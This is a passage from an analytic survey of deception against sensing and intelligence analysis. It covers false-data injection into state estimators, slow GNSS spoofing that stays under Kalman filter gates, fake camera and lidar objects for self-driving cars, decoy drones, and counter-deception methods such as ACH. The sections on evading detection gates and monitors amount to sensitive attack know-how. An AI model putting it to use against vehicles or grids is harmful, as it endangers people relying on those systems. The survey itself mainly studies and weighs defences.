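Red can do this with access to only some of the sensors. Liu and colleagues show that with m readings and n unknowns, an attacker with access to any m − n + 1 sensors can always introduce some undetectable error. In the road example, any two of the three sensors are enough. Large sparse networks often require fewer. In a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually put a chosen error into one chosen variable by altering ten meters.

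The attacker must know H, which in a power grid means the current layout of the network. Liu and colleagues stress that this layout changes often and that control centres guard it. They also used a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate for large grids, and said that experienced operators might notice something odd. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) weakens some of these limits with an attack on nonlinear state estimation that does not require knowing the lines' electrical properties. On a battlefield, knowing H means knowing roughly what Blue's sensors measure and from where, which Red can often work out by watching Blue's drones.

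If Red cannot alter every reading that Hc requires, it may still succeed by altering most of them. Many systems respond to an alarm by discarding the readings that fit worst until the rest agree. *Jamming aided Generalized Data Attacks* (2015) shows that if Red alters more than half of the readings involved, the system can mistake the unaltered ones for bad data and discard them.

Choosing which sensors to corrupt on a limited budget can be hard. Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025), in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, studied a defender who swaps the colours of navigation beacons to steer an intruding robot towards a guard tower. They proved that choosing the best swaps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. This gives Blue little protection, because Red only needs a deception that works well enough. Liu and colleagues'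 shortcut took about a tenth of a second on an ordinary PC to find a four-meter attack on the same test grid. Rahmani and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows all the robot's decision rules and chooses the swaps once, before the robot starts.

### Drifting past a tracking filter

A tracker has further protection because it stores an estimate of where the target was a moment ago. The standard method, the Kalman filter, repeatedly predicts the next position from the last estimate, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new reading. The less certain the prediction is compared with the reading, the further it moves. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the innovation. Most trackers also have a gate, which divides the innovation by its expected size, squares the result and rejects the reading if this score is too high. A common limit for a single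 measurement is 3.841, which ordinary noise exceeds one time in 20.

Suppose readings typically differ from the filter's prediction by about 5 metres, and the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way to each reading. A false reading 50 metres from the prediction scores (50/5)² = 100, and the gate rejects it. One 4 metres away scores 0.64, so the gate accepts it and the estimate moves 0.8 metres. If Red keeps each false reading 4 metres ahead of the latest prediction, the estimate is 48 metres wrong after 60 readings, though none has scored above 0.64. The gate fails because it compares each reading with a prediction that earlier false readings have already shifted.

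A second sensor that the opponent has not tampered with should pull the estimate back towards the truth. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drift with Devil* on the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system, which fuses satellite positioning, motion sensors and lidar. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, which the software matches to a detailed map. They added false satellite positions to recorded drives and found that fusion did help. In 71% of cases, even the most effective attack moved the estimated position by less than 50 centimetres, and putting a car off the road takes more than 90.

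In a few of the other cases, however, the error grew exponentially. This happened when the filter's position estimate was uncertain, for instance because of sensor noise, and the filter therefore gave the satellite reading a large weight. The estimate moved so far that the correct lidar readings looked like outliers, and the filter rejected them. With the best attack settings for each drive, an attacker who waited for such moments pushed the estimate off the road in at least 97% of two-minute attempts and into the opposing lane in at least 91%. When the attacker had to choose the settings from earlier trial runs, success fell to between 80% and 85%.

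Innovations that are individually harmless can look suspicious together, because random errors should fall on both sides of the prediction. In the 48-metre example, the average of 25 innovations would typically be within a metre of zero, but Red's drift makes it 4 metres. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, used simulated drones to test a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of innovations. The autopilot's gate never raised an alarm, while the monitor detected all 20 attacks at each drift rate from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. The monitor also raised one false alarm in ten runs without an attack, but that is too few runs to establish its real false-alarm rate.

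*GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes an innovation test that reliably detected a strong false signal on three phones. But the innovations also grew when satellite signals were weak or bounced off surroundings. A threshold low enough to detect a patient attacker may therefore also cause false alarms on many ordinary streets.

Park and Yoo mainly study drones that check their satellite positions against measured distances to one another. If Red shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount, the distances between those positions do not change. The road example has the same weakness. Moving both A and B by one kilometre requires false readings only from sensors 1 and 2, because the gap between A and B stays the same. One published distance check flagged the common shift in only 1.7% of cases, below its designed false-alarm rate of 5%.

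Breaking this symmetry requires a reference outside the satellite system, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. Park and Yoo call it an anchor and calculate how slow a drift it can detect when its own readings slowly drift. Let γ be the anchor's drift rate, v the attack's, T the length of the flight and t the time at which the attack starts. To avoid constant false alarms, Blue must tolerate a discrepancy of γT. In the worst case the anchor drifts in the same direction as the attack, which hides another γT of it. The attack becomes visible only if v(T − t) exceeds 2γT, so the slowest detectable drift is

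v = 2γ/(1 − t/T)

If the attack starts a quarter of the way through the flight, this is 2.67γ. In simulation it was 2.66γ plus about 1.3 centimetres a second for ordinary noise. If the anchor drifts by one centimetre a second, Red can therefore drift at almost 4 centimetres a second without being noticed, which adds up to about 12 metres over the last 300 seconds of a 400-second flight. A drift that starts slowly and speeds up later goes unnoticed for even longer.

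Another defence relies on a ground transmitter being much closer to the drones than any satellite, so its signal reaches each drone from a slightly different angle and distance. In the simulations of *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), the strength of this evidence of spoofing rose with about the fourth power of the swarm's width and fell with the square of the distance to the transmitter. The evidence was about 123 times as strong for a 300-metre swarm as for a 90-metre one. Red can still evade the test if it can transmit from further away.

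### Do more kinds of sensor help?

Engineers often combine cameras, lidar and radar on the assumption that an attacker who fools one will not fool the others. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception and found limited testing in real conditions. Most studies covered attacks on a single type of sensor, and few covered attacks on the fusion step. The exceptions include physical objects that interfere with lidar, camera and radar at once, and false lidar points placed to stay consistent with the camera's view.

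Two of the same researchers, Khan and Hasan (2026), then tried to make camera and lidar data agree on an object that was not there. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, they added an image patch and a matching cluster of lidar points to 400 recorded street scenes. The perception software reported the false object in 342 of them (85.5%), and fake cars succeeded slightly more often than fake pedestrians.

This result is weaker than it looks. Khan and Hasan edited the data directly, without lasers or other attack hardware, so the experiment assumes that a real attacker could produce equally clean signals at a moving car. They also copied their phantoms from real cars and pedestrians in the same data set. A detector that recognises real cars should recognise most of the copies, and the success rate may largely measure that. The software relied on PointPillars, which Khan and colleagues' review lists as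 a lidar method, so it is unclear from the 85.5% figure alone how much the matching camera image contributed. The experiment does support the narrower claim that agreement between sensors offers no protection once Red can write to all of them.

The benefit of adding sensors depends on how Blue combines their reports and on what Red wants, even when Red must fool each sensor separately. Suppose Red has a 0.3 probability of fooling any one sensor, whether by making it miss a real target or report a false one.

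| Blue believes an object is there if | Red succeeds in planting a false object | Red succeeds in hiding a real one |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor reports it | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| all three sensors report it | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| any of three sensors reports it | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| at least two of three report it | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Requiring all three sensors to agree makes decoys nearly useless, but it makes concealment easier than it was with one sensor because Red only has to hide from one of the three. A majority rule gives a modest improvement against both decoys and concealment. But if a single plan affects all three sensors at once and works with probability 0.3, every figure in the table becomes 0.30 and the extra sensors add nothing.

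In Park and Yoo's simulations, the benefit of adding sensors also depended on whether they could fail together. Adding independent anchors of different kinds reduced the slowest detectable drift from 10 to 6 centimetres a second, or to 2 if the researchers specified which anchor the detector should trust. A 10% rate of common failure among the anchors cut detection from 100% to 17%. Similarly, a thermal camera adds little to an ordinary one if Red's dummy tank has a heater inside, but a lot if the dummy is only painted plywood.

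### Decoys and false radio traffic in Ukraine

In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), Édouard Maurin describes making a false radio call from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk on the night of 5 January 2025. His side did not know who held a trench that its soldiers were due to occupy the next day, but it knew that Russian forces were listening. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone overhead showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to search the trench.

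When a single channel produced a surprising report, the Russian side looked for a second source, as a careful fusion system should. But checking the report exposed its soldiers. Deception can therefore help the deceiver even when the observer is sceptical, if verifying a report requires someone to move.

Decoy drones exploit the observer's caution in a different way. Maurin writes that since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, alongside armed Shahed drones. Both decoys carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make them resemble a Shahed. He cites media reports that half of the drones in these attacks were decoys.

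At that rate, if a radar cannot tell the two apart, each track is equally likely to be an armed drone or a decoy. Firing is still worthwhile whenever half the damage an armed drone would do exceeds the price of the interceptor. Ukraine must therefore often fire at decoys even when its estimate of the odds is perfectly calibrated, so a decoy can work without making anyone believe something false. Maurin estimates that a decoy costs under $10,000 and a Western interceptor missile several hundred thousand dollars or more. Ukraine has responded partly with cheaper interceptors, such as the Sting drone, which costs about $2,500. It has also built its own long-range decoy, Spectr.

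Maurin argues that deception should now target automated sensing and classification as well as human commanders. He runs a company that makes decoys, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and he says he is proposing the effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it. He also concedes that a classifier trained on confirmed examples will learn to recognise a known decoy, which suggests that each design will work only for a limited time, provided Red has not corrupted the training data too.

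### Defences and what they assume

The simplest defence limits how far any one reading can move the result. Suppose a vehicle is 1,000 metres away and seven honest sensors give 940, 960, 980, 1,000, 1,020, 1,040 and 1,060. Red controls two more and makes both report 2,000. The ordinary average of all nine is 1,222 metres. A trimmed average, which first drops the two highest and two lowest readings, is 1,020. Red gains nothing by exaggerating, since two false readings of 1,060 would have produced the same result. If Blue drops as many readings from each end as there are corrupted sensors, the result always lies within the range of the honest readings.

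To use a trimmed average, Blue must know the largest number of sensors Red could have corrupted, and that number must be less than half of the total. Trimming also assumes that all the sensors are measuring the same thing and that uncorrupted ones roughly agree. The second assumption is risky in warfare. If eight drones see a decoy headquarters and one has flown far enough to see the real one, a trimmed average discards the only correct report.

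Reputation systems weight each source by its record. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes isolating any node whose reports depart from the statistics of honest sensors, which requires Blue to know those statistics. A record also takes time to build, and Red can use that time to make a source look reliable. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* considers corrupted sensors that sometimes behave honestly to avoid detection. Suppose a source has been right 50 times out of 50 on small matters. A standard estimate of its reliability is 51/52, so its next report gets a likelihood ratio of about 51, while an ordinary two-road observer's report gets 4. If Red has been saving this source for one important lie, the reputation system gives that lie a likelihood ratio about 13 times that of the ordinary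 observer's report.

A more secure approach is to protect a few well-chosen sensors, since Red cannot add Hc to the readings if doing so requires changing a protected one. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) gives methods for finding the smallest set of meters that, once secured, rules out undetectable errors in chosen variables. In the road example, securing sensor 1 protects only A's position. Securing any two of the three sensors protects both positions, because two true readings are enough to determine them. Park and Yoo's anchors serve the same purpose. In their simulations, false satellite signals shifted the drones' apparent positions by 10 metres, and a swarm with trusted anchors recovered the true positions with a median error of about 40 centimetres. The method fails if Red controls most of the anchors.

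Securing a sensor and its data link stops Red from altering a reading after the sensor has made it. But even if Blue physically secures a camera, encrypts its link and guards the computer that receives its pictures, the camera will still send an accurate picture of a dummy tank.

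## Treating deception as a rival hypothesis

An accurate picture of a dummy tank misleads Blue only if nobody asks whether the tank is real. Intelligence agencies have a written procedure for asking, in which analysts list several explanations of the evidence and compare them. One explanation can be that Red is staging the evidence. Later researchers turned the procedure into a probability calculation that a computer can run.

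### Heuer's matrix

Heuer devised this procedure, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), at the CIA in the 1970s. The usual version comes from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts. He complained that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and check whether the evidence fits it. The evidence usually fits, but much of it fits other answers too.

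His chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything one would expect to see but has not seen.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
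4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Judge each hypothesis by looking for evidence against it. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely.
6. Find the few items on which the conclusion depends, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the favourite.
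8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Step 3 differs most from how analysts usually work. Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to choose between the hypotheses, and he illustrates the idea with a patient's temperature. A fever is good evidence that somebody is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have. He also works through an example, with invented evidence, about whether Iraq would retaliate after American forces bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein gets the same mark in every column, because he might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it were planning to retaliate.

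In step 1, Heuer warns against dropping a deception hypothesis just because no evidence supports it, since a well-run deception leaves little evidence. In step 3, analysts can add a score for how easily Red could have faked each item. In step 6, they consider, from the viewpoint of Red's deception planner, the motive and means for deception and what Red could gain or lose by it.

Keeping the deception hypothesis alive carries a risk. If analysts never count a lack of evidence against deception, they can never reject it, and they repeat the mistake of the Iraq analysts in 2002. Heuer allows analysts to drop the hypothesis after a systematic search has found nothing. Making the hypothesis specific also helps. "Red is deceiving us" fits any observation, but "Red will attack on the right and is using ten lorries and a transmitter to fake an attack on the left" implies that there are few infantry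 on the left, which a patrol can check.

### Krypton in the desert

Stech and Elsässer (2004) argued in *Midway Revisited* that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can make analysts easier to deceive. They object that analysts judge how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, p(H|E), without asking how often that evidence appears when the hypothesis is false, p(E|not H). An adversary can exploit this by producing evidence that usually accompanies one course of action while following another.

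In their example, inspectors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Krypton is a by-product of uranium enrichment, so the analyst concludes that the country is probably enriching uranium and has a nuclear weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and an oil-producing country has many pipelines. (The krypton that real inspectors look for comes mainly from reprocessing spent reactor fuel, not from enrichment, but this does not affect the logic.)

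Stech and Elsässer give no figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose one such country in ten is enriching uranium, and inspectors would detect krypton in 90% of those.

| Krypton in a country that is not enriching | p(krypton \| not enriching) | Probability of enrichment after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.05 | 67% |
| Rare, but one country in five releases it as a bluff | 0.24 | 29% |
| Common, because of pipelines | 0.60 | 14% |

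They also suggest the bluff in the middle row, in which a government without a programme might release krypton on purpose as a cheap way to deter its neighbours. The gas and the detector are the same in all three rows.

Pope and Jøsang (2005) replied in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* that Stech and Elsässer had read Heuer too narrowly, since he never says which of the two conditional probabilities analysts should use. Heuer's chapter supports their reply. It suggests filling each cell by asking how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is p(E|H). An analyst who gave "enrichment", "pipeline testing" and "bluff" a column each would mark krypton as consistent with all three and see that it does little to distinguish them. Stech and Elsässer's criticism still holds when the matrix has no column for the innocent or deceptive explanation, and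 it holds for base rates, which the matrix leaves out.

Pope and Jøsang later found two other weaknesses that a deceiver could exploit. In *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, they and McAnally objected to step 4 because Red will concentrate on faking or hiding the strongest indicators, so only the weak ones may still reflect the truth. Five independent items that each favor the right road by only 1.5 to 1 together favor it by 7.6 to 1. That is nearly enough to cancel one planted item that favors the left by 8 to 1, but an analyst who deletes the weak items keeps only the planted one.

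Their other objection is to step 5, which eliminates hypotheses by looking for contrary evidence. Scientists can do this because no one is planting false evidence. Heuer says that one inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis, so a single forged document could eliminate the true one. Pope and colleagues point out that when the sources are untrustworthy, the hypothesis with the most evidence against it can be the right one.

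### From a matrix to a network

Stech and Elsässer's variant is called ACH-CD, for "counter-deception". They wrote two programs for it. The one for tactical problems works in four stages:

1. The analyst states one or more goals that Red might have.
2. A planning program generates courses of action that would reach each goal, including deceptive ones.
3. The program converts these plans into a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Pilditch and colleagues used for their corrupt inspectors.
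4. For every event in the network, it calculates p(E|H)/p(E|not H), the likelihood ratio, and ranks the events by its logarithm. An uninformative event scores zero.

They leave the prior odds out of the ranking because analysts' priors are likely to be biased and do not affect which observations are most informative. The table applies the idea to the two roads, with H standing for "the attack will come on the right". The probabilities are invented and assume that Red is not yet hiding or faking anything.

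| Observation | If the attack is on the right | If it is on the left | Ratio | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging equipment near the right road | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | Red must hide it |
| Lorries on the road behind both fronts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | It tells Blue nothing |
| Artillery shells stacked by the left road | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.125 | Red would fake it |
| No shells by the left road | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | Blue should check for it |

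Blue can use the list to send its drones where they will collect the most useful information. The list also helps Blue ignore the lorries, which an analyst who already expected an attack on the left might have counted as confirmation. Stech and Elsässer note that a deception planner can use the same list to decide what to hide and what to fake.

If Red stacks empty shell crates by the left road before 60% of its attacks on the right, the probability of seeing "shells" there before a right attack rises from 0.10 to 0.64. The ratio becomes 0.8, and the sighting is almost worthless as evidence. ACH-CD allows for this only if someone has entered the deceptive plan as a course of action and estimated how often Red would use it. Evidence that is harder to fake stays more useful. Bridging equipment is an example, because Red has little of it and needs the real equipment wherever it plans to cross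 a river.

Their other program deals with strategic questions, such as whether Iran has a nuclear weapons programme, for which no planning program can generate the options. Analysts supply the hypotheses, and the software adds one called "Other" to complete the list. The analysts then estimate both probabilities for every pairing of evidence and hypothesis. Stech and Elsässer say this takes longer than any other step. With 20 items of evidence and four hypotheses, analysts must make 160 estimates.

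### One bad source or one plan

A single report can look the same whether the trouble lies in one source or comes from the opponent's plan. A picture may be blank because of fog or because Red released smoke, and an agent may invent a report because he wants more money or because he works for the other side. Stech and Elsässer call trouble in a single source "local" denial or deception, and they include honest faults such as a broken sensor. They call it "global" when it comes from the opponent's plan.

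The difference between local problems and a deception plan shows up across many reports. Local problems seldom form a pattern, whereas a plan has to produce the same false picture in every channel for as long as it runs. Three blank cameras therefore suggest a single cause more than three separate faults, as did the unanimous reports on the two roads. But fog can cover all three cameras as easily as smoke can, so Blue still has to find out whether Red is responsible.

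Stech and Elsässer draw on R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. Jones advised examining an anomaly through several kinds of source, such as intercepted signals, photographs and published material, and at higher and lower resolution. He also advised comparing more than averages. A real headquarters might send 40 radio messages a day on average, with 15 on a quiet day and 90 before an operation. A fake one that sends between 38 and 42 every day has the right average but too little variation.

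Jones's third piece of advice was to provoke the enemy into giving something away. American codebreakers did this before the Battle of Midway in 1942. They knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF" and suspected it was Midway. The Midway garrison sent an uncoded message to Hawaii saying that it was short of water. Japanese radio intelligence then reported that "AF" was short of water, which confirmed the target. Such a test gives Blue evidence that Red did not choose to supply, although Red can stage its response if it recognises the test.

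Jones's methods depend on somebody having noticed the anomaly. Stech and Elsässer define an anomaly as anything inconsistent with what the analyst currently believes, so an ordinary event can count. Analysts often notice anomalies but attribute them to a gap in collection or a processing error. To find them, Stech and Elsässer draw on work by J. Busby and Whaley, whose six tricks of hiding and showing were described earlier. In Busby and Whaley's method, the analyst looks for incongruities, which are details that do not fit what the thing is supposed to be, and considers which kinds of collection would reveal them. Stech and Elsässer list typical signs of each kind of trick. Something invented tends to lack a history, while an imitation may produce too many of one sign and none of another, such as heavy radio traffic from a fleet that no pilot has seen.

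### Midway with hindsight

In June 1942 the Japanese navy sailed to invade Midway and destroy what remained of the American fleet. Three American carriers were waiting, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers. American intelligence had reconstructed over 90% of the Japanese plan from decoded messages. The Americans had also used false radio traffic to suggest that their carriers were still thousands of kilometres away in the South Pacific. Stech and Elsässer asked what Japanese planners could have concluded from the evidence they had.

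The planners had discussed three possibilities before sailing. The Americans might be surprised and send their carriers to retake the island, as the plan assumed; they might be surprised and not respond; or they might know of the attack and be waiting. In war games in early May, someone raised the danger of American carriers appearing on the flank, but the umpire's rulings cut short any serious planning for it. The planners had therefore discussed the correct hypothesis, but in Stech and Elsässer's account, they considered the possibilities one at a time and never tested all the evidence against all of them.

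Some evidence supported the plan. Japanese aircrews had seen two American carriers near the Solomon Islands in mid-May, and radio intercepts kept placing them in the South Pacific. Other evidence pointed to an ambush. American forces shot down every long-range reconnaissance flight to Midway and occupied the reef where Japanese flying boats were to refuel on their way to scout Pearl Harbor. By the end of May, patrols from Midway were flying out 700 miles instead of 500, and urgent radio traffic around Hawaii had risen sharply. Nobody had seen an American carrier in the South Pacific since mid-May.

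Stech and Elsässer scored 18 items against the three hypotheses, once by ACH and once by ACH-CD.

| Items for / against / uncertain | Surprised, will respond | Surprised, will not respond | Waiting near Midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACH | 9 / 9 / 0 | 7 / 6 / 5 | 10 / 7 / 1 |
| ACH-CD | 8 / 9 / 1 | 9 / 8 / 1 | 9 / 7 / 2 |

They conclude, reasonably, that the evidence did not single out the hypothesis on which the navy had staked its carriers. The matrices do not single out the ambush either. By Heuer's rule of fewest items against, ACH favors the wrong answer, that the Americans would not respond. ACH-CD favors the ambush by one item. But the list includes a scout's report of American carriers at 8.20 on 4 June, the morning of the battle, when it was too late to change the plan. Without that report, "will not respond" and "waiting" tie at seven items against. Several other items are Japanese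 staff estimates, which are opinions about the evidence. One of them, from 2 June, is the Naval Staff's own conclusion that the Americans might be preparing an ambush. (The carrier force never received it.)

The Bayesian network gave a far more decisive result. Stech and Elsässer started it with prior probabilities of their own.

| American response | Prior | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
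| Surprised, will respond | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Surprised, will not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Waiting near Midway | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

In a separate run, entering only the signs of possible denial and deception raised the probability of an ambush from 9% to over 85%.

Moving from 9% to 98% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 500. With evidence that strong, the prior matters little, since even a planner who began at 1% would have reached 83%. The result depends on the conditional probabilities, which Stech and Elsässer chose 62 years later, knowing who won, to represent what a counter-deception analyst would expect. If the true combined ratio had been 20, the probability of an ambush would have been 66%.

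Such a reconstruction can show that the Japanese navy held enough evidence to justify doubt, and that a network can combine that evidence. It cannot show that an analyst in May 1942 would have picked these 18 items out of thousands of reports or given them these weights. Radio intelligence had also correctly placed American carriers in the Coral Sea only a few weeks earlier, so trusting it again was reasonable. The reconstruction does not measure how often the method would mistake real radio traffic for deception, which would require running it on operations in which the traffic was real.

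### Carrying doubt through the calculation

A figure of 98% that rests on guessed inputs looks more certain than it is. The version of ACH by Pope and Jøsang, called ACH-SL, keeps track of this kind of doubt. It uses subjective logic, in which an opinion about a statement has three parts that add up to one: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. It also has a base rate a, which applies where evidence is lacking. The corresponding probability is

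P = b + a × u

Suppose Blue is assessing whether an agent works for Red. If Blue knows only that 5% of such agents do, then u = 1, a = 0.05 and P = 0.05. If Blue has investigated him thoroughly and has only slight doubts left, it might hold b = 0.05, d = 0.95 and u = 0, which also gives P = 0.05. An ordinary probability is the same in both cases. In subjective logic, a conclusion that rests on the uninvestigated agent keeps much of its uncertainty, so the commander can see that another source would help.

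Analysts using ACH-SL judge each hypothesis twice, once assuming the evidence is present and once assuming it is absent, before they decide whether the evidence is true. That makes it harder to adjust the model to fit a report that has just come in. They also separate causes from symptoms. Low air pressure helps to cause rain, so it is natural to estimate the chance of rain given low pressure. A soggy lawn is a symptom of rain, so it is more natural to estimate how often lawns are soggy when it has rained and when it hasn't. Pope and Jøsang let analysts answer whichever question suits the evidence, and the software converts the answer. An enemy's state of mind counts as a cause, and Pope and colleagues warn that analysts who try to estimate its probability given the hypothesis, p(E|H), are likely to confuse that with p(H|E).

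The software also calculates how diagnostic each item is, so analysts don't need to discard the weak ones. Pope and colleagues give an invented problem in which the strong evidence clearly favors one hypothesis, but restoring four weak items reduces its lead. They suggest that such a conflict between strong and weak evidence may be a sign of deception, particularly if the weak items would have been hard to fake. The suggestion is sensible, but an invented problem cannot show how often real conflicts of this kind come from deception rather than ordinary noise.

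Missing evidence can also expose a deception. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that Bayesian networks identified deception better when they included negative evidence as well as positive. Midway suggests a reason, because the Americans could easily fake radio traffic from the South Pacific but could not fake sightings of carriers that were elsewhere. As with the silent watcher by the left road, the weight of the missing sightings depends on how likely Japanese patrols were to find carriers if they had been there, so Blue needs to record where it has looked.

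### Do analysts judge better with ACH?

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested ACH on working analysts, which few earlier studies had done. The researchers recruited 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job, and randomly chose half to take a half-day course in ACH.

All 50 analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in every tribe. Bayes' rule gives a 46% probability that he belonged to the tribe with 30% of the population, and 31% for the tribe with 45%.

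| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH changed how the analysts worked but didn't make them noticeably more accurate. The groups were too small to rule out a real effect, since the results are compatible with ACH raising the success rate by almost 30 percentage points or lowering it by about 24. About half of the untrained analysts used the population shares as base rates, but hardly any of the trained ones did. This result is clearer, and it supports Stech and Elsässer's complaint. Deception is uncommon, so analysts who neglect base rates will badly misjudge how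 likely it is.

The trained analysts also did not follow the procedure closely. Only five of the 25 chose a tribe by counting contrary evidence alone, as step 5 requires. The British Defence Intelligence handbook departs from the procedure too. According to Dhami and colleagues, it tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. This is closer to what Stech and Elsässer wanted, but the likelihoods should be multiplied, not added.

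Earlier studies were smaller. One, reviewed by Dhami and colleagues, had 24 participants. ACH reduced the tendency to favor an initial belief among participants with no experience of analysis, but not among those with experience. In another study, nine student groups all used a shared version of ACH and still showed the bias, most strongly when members started with similar beliefs.

None of this tests ACH against a deceiver. Dhami and colleagues told participants that the prisoner had taken a truth serum, so every fact was accurate. They argue that if a method does not help when all the information is accurate, it is unlikely to help when some is false. A good counter-argument is that the experiment supplied all four hypotheses, while ACH may be most useful in getting people to write down one they would otherwise have left out, such as "this is a feint". A fair test would leave deception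 off the list of hypotheses and count how many analysts added it, both when the evidence hid a deception and when it did not.

### The cost of suspicion

Any method for detecting deception will sometimes raise false alarms. A test might catch 80% of deceptions and raise a false alarm in 10% of honest cases. If 5% of cases involve deception, then 1,000 cases include 50 deceptions and 950 honest cases. The test would catch 40 of the deceptions and raise 95 false alarms, so about 30% of its 135 alarms would be correct.

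| How often deception occurs | Share of alarms that are right | Share of cases without an alarm that are deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

If 5% of cases involve deception, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more deceptions. Catching every deception would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 30% to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to 68%. Adding a second test as accurate as the original, and counting only cases where both gave an alarm, would raise it to 77% if the tests' errors were independent. The need for independent errors is another reason to follow Jones's advice to use different kinds of sources.

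Unaided human judgement is far worse than this test. *Detecting Deception in the Military Infosphere* (Burgoon, Nunamaker and colleagues, 2007) reports that people can tell lies from truth with about 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If that figure applies equally to lies and truths, and 5% of statements are lies, fewer than 6% of the statements that people call lies are actually lies. Burgoon and colleagues ran 27 experiments with 3,380 participants and built software that classified statements by their language. In field studies, the software correctly classified about 90% of both liars and truth-tellers. Even with that accuracy, if 5% of statements are lies, only 32% of the statements it flags would be lies. The cues also varied from study to study, and the researchers found it hard to establish who had actually lied. Both problems would be at least as serious for a test that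 looks for feints.

An alarm that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. If an alarm has a 30% chance of being right, a precaution that would prevent the whole loss is worth taking when Blue's loss from the deception would be more than about 3.4 times the burden of the precaution. Sending another scout plane before Midway would easily have met that test, while cancelling the invasion would have needed a stronger case. Treating every alarm as proof and discarding the reports behind it would be a serious mistake, because 70% of those reports are honest.

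Red can also exploit Blue's suspicion. Stech and Elsässer describe a trick called the "double play", in which Red reveals signs of its real plan in a weak and suspicious form so that Blue will dismiss them as a plant. For example, if Blue has just learned to distrust convenient radio intercepts, Red can send its real orders by radio.

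## Estimation as a game against a deceiver

The double play works because Red knows how suspicious Blue is, and no fixed level of suspicion is safe against an opponent who knows it. In *Robustness Against Deception in Unmanned Vehicle Decision Making*, McEneaney and Singh (2007) treated this as a game theory problem. They looked for the action that minimizes Blue's losses when Red deceives as well as it can, and compared this approach with two simpler methods in a simulated battle.

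### Two aircraft against four tanks

In the game, Red has four ground units, such as tanks, and can approach a valuable Blue asset by two routes. Red captures the asset if at least one real unit reaches it before time runs out. Blue has two unmanned aircraft that can destroy Red's units. The units cannot shoot back, but an aircraft needs at least two time steps to cross from one route to the other, so sending it to the wrong one is a serious mistake. Red can use stealth to hide units on one route and decoys to exaggerate its numbers on the other. At the end, Blue loses 1 point for each surviving Red unit and 20 points if Red has captured the asset.

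Red always knows the true state of the game, while Blue has only its observations. Blue can keep a belief q, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After each observation it updates q by Bayes' rule, and between observations it carries q forward according to how units are likely to move. Both steps depend on Red's actions. For instance, seeing only one unit on the left means something different if Red is using stealth there. Blue does not know Red's actions, and the three methods differ mainly in how they deal with that.

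### Acting on one state

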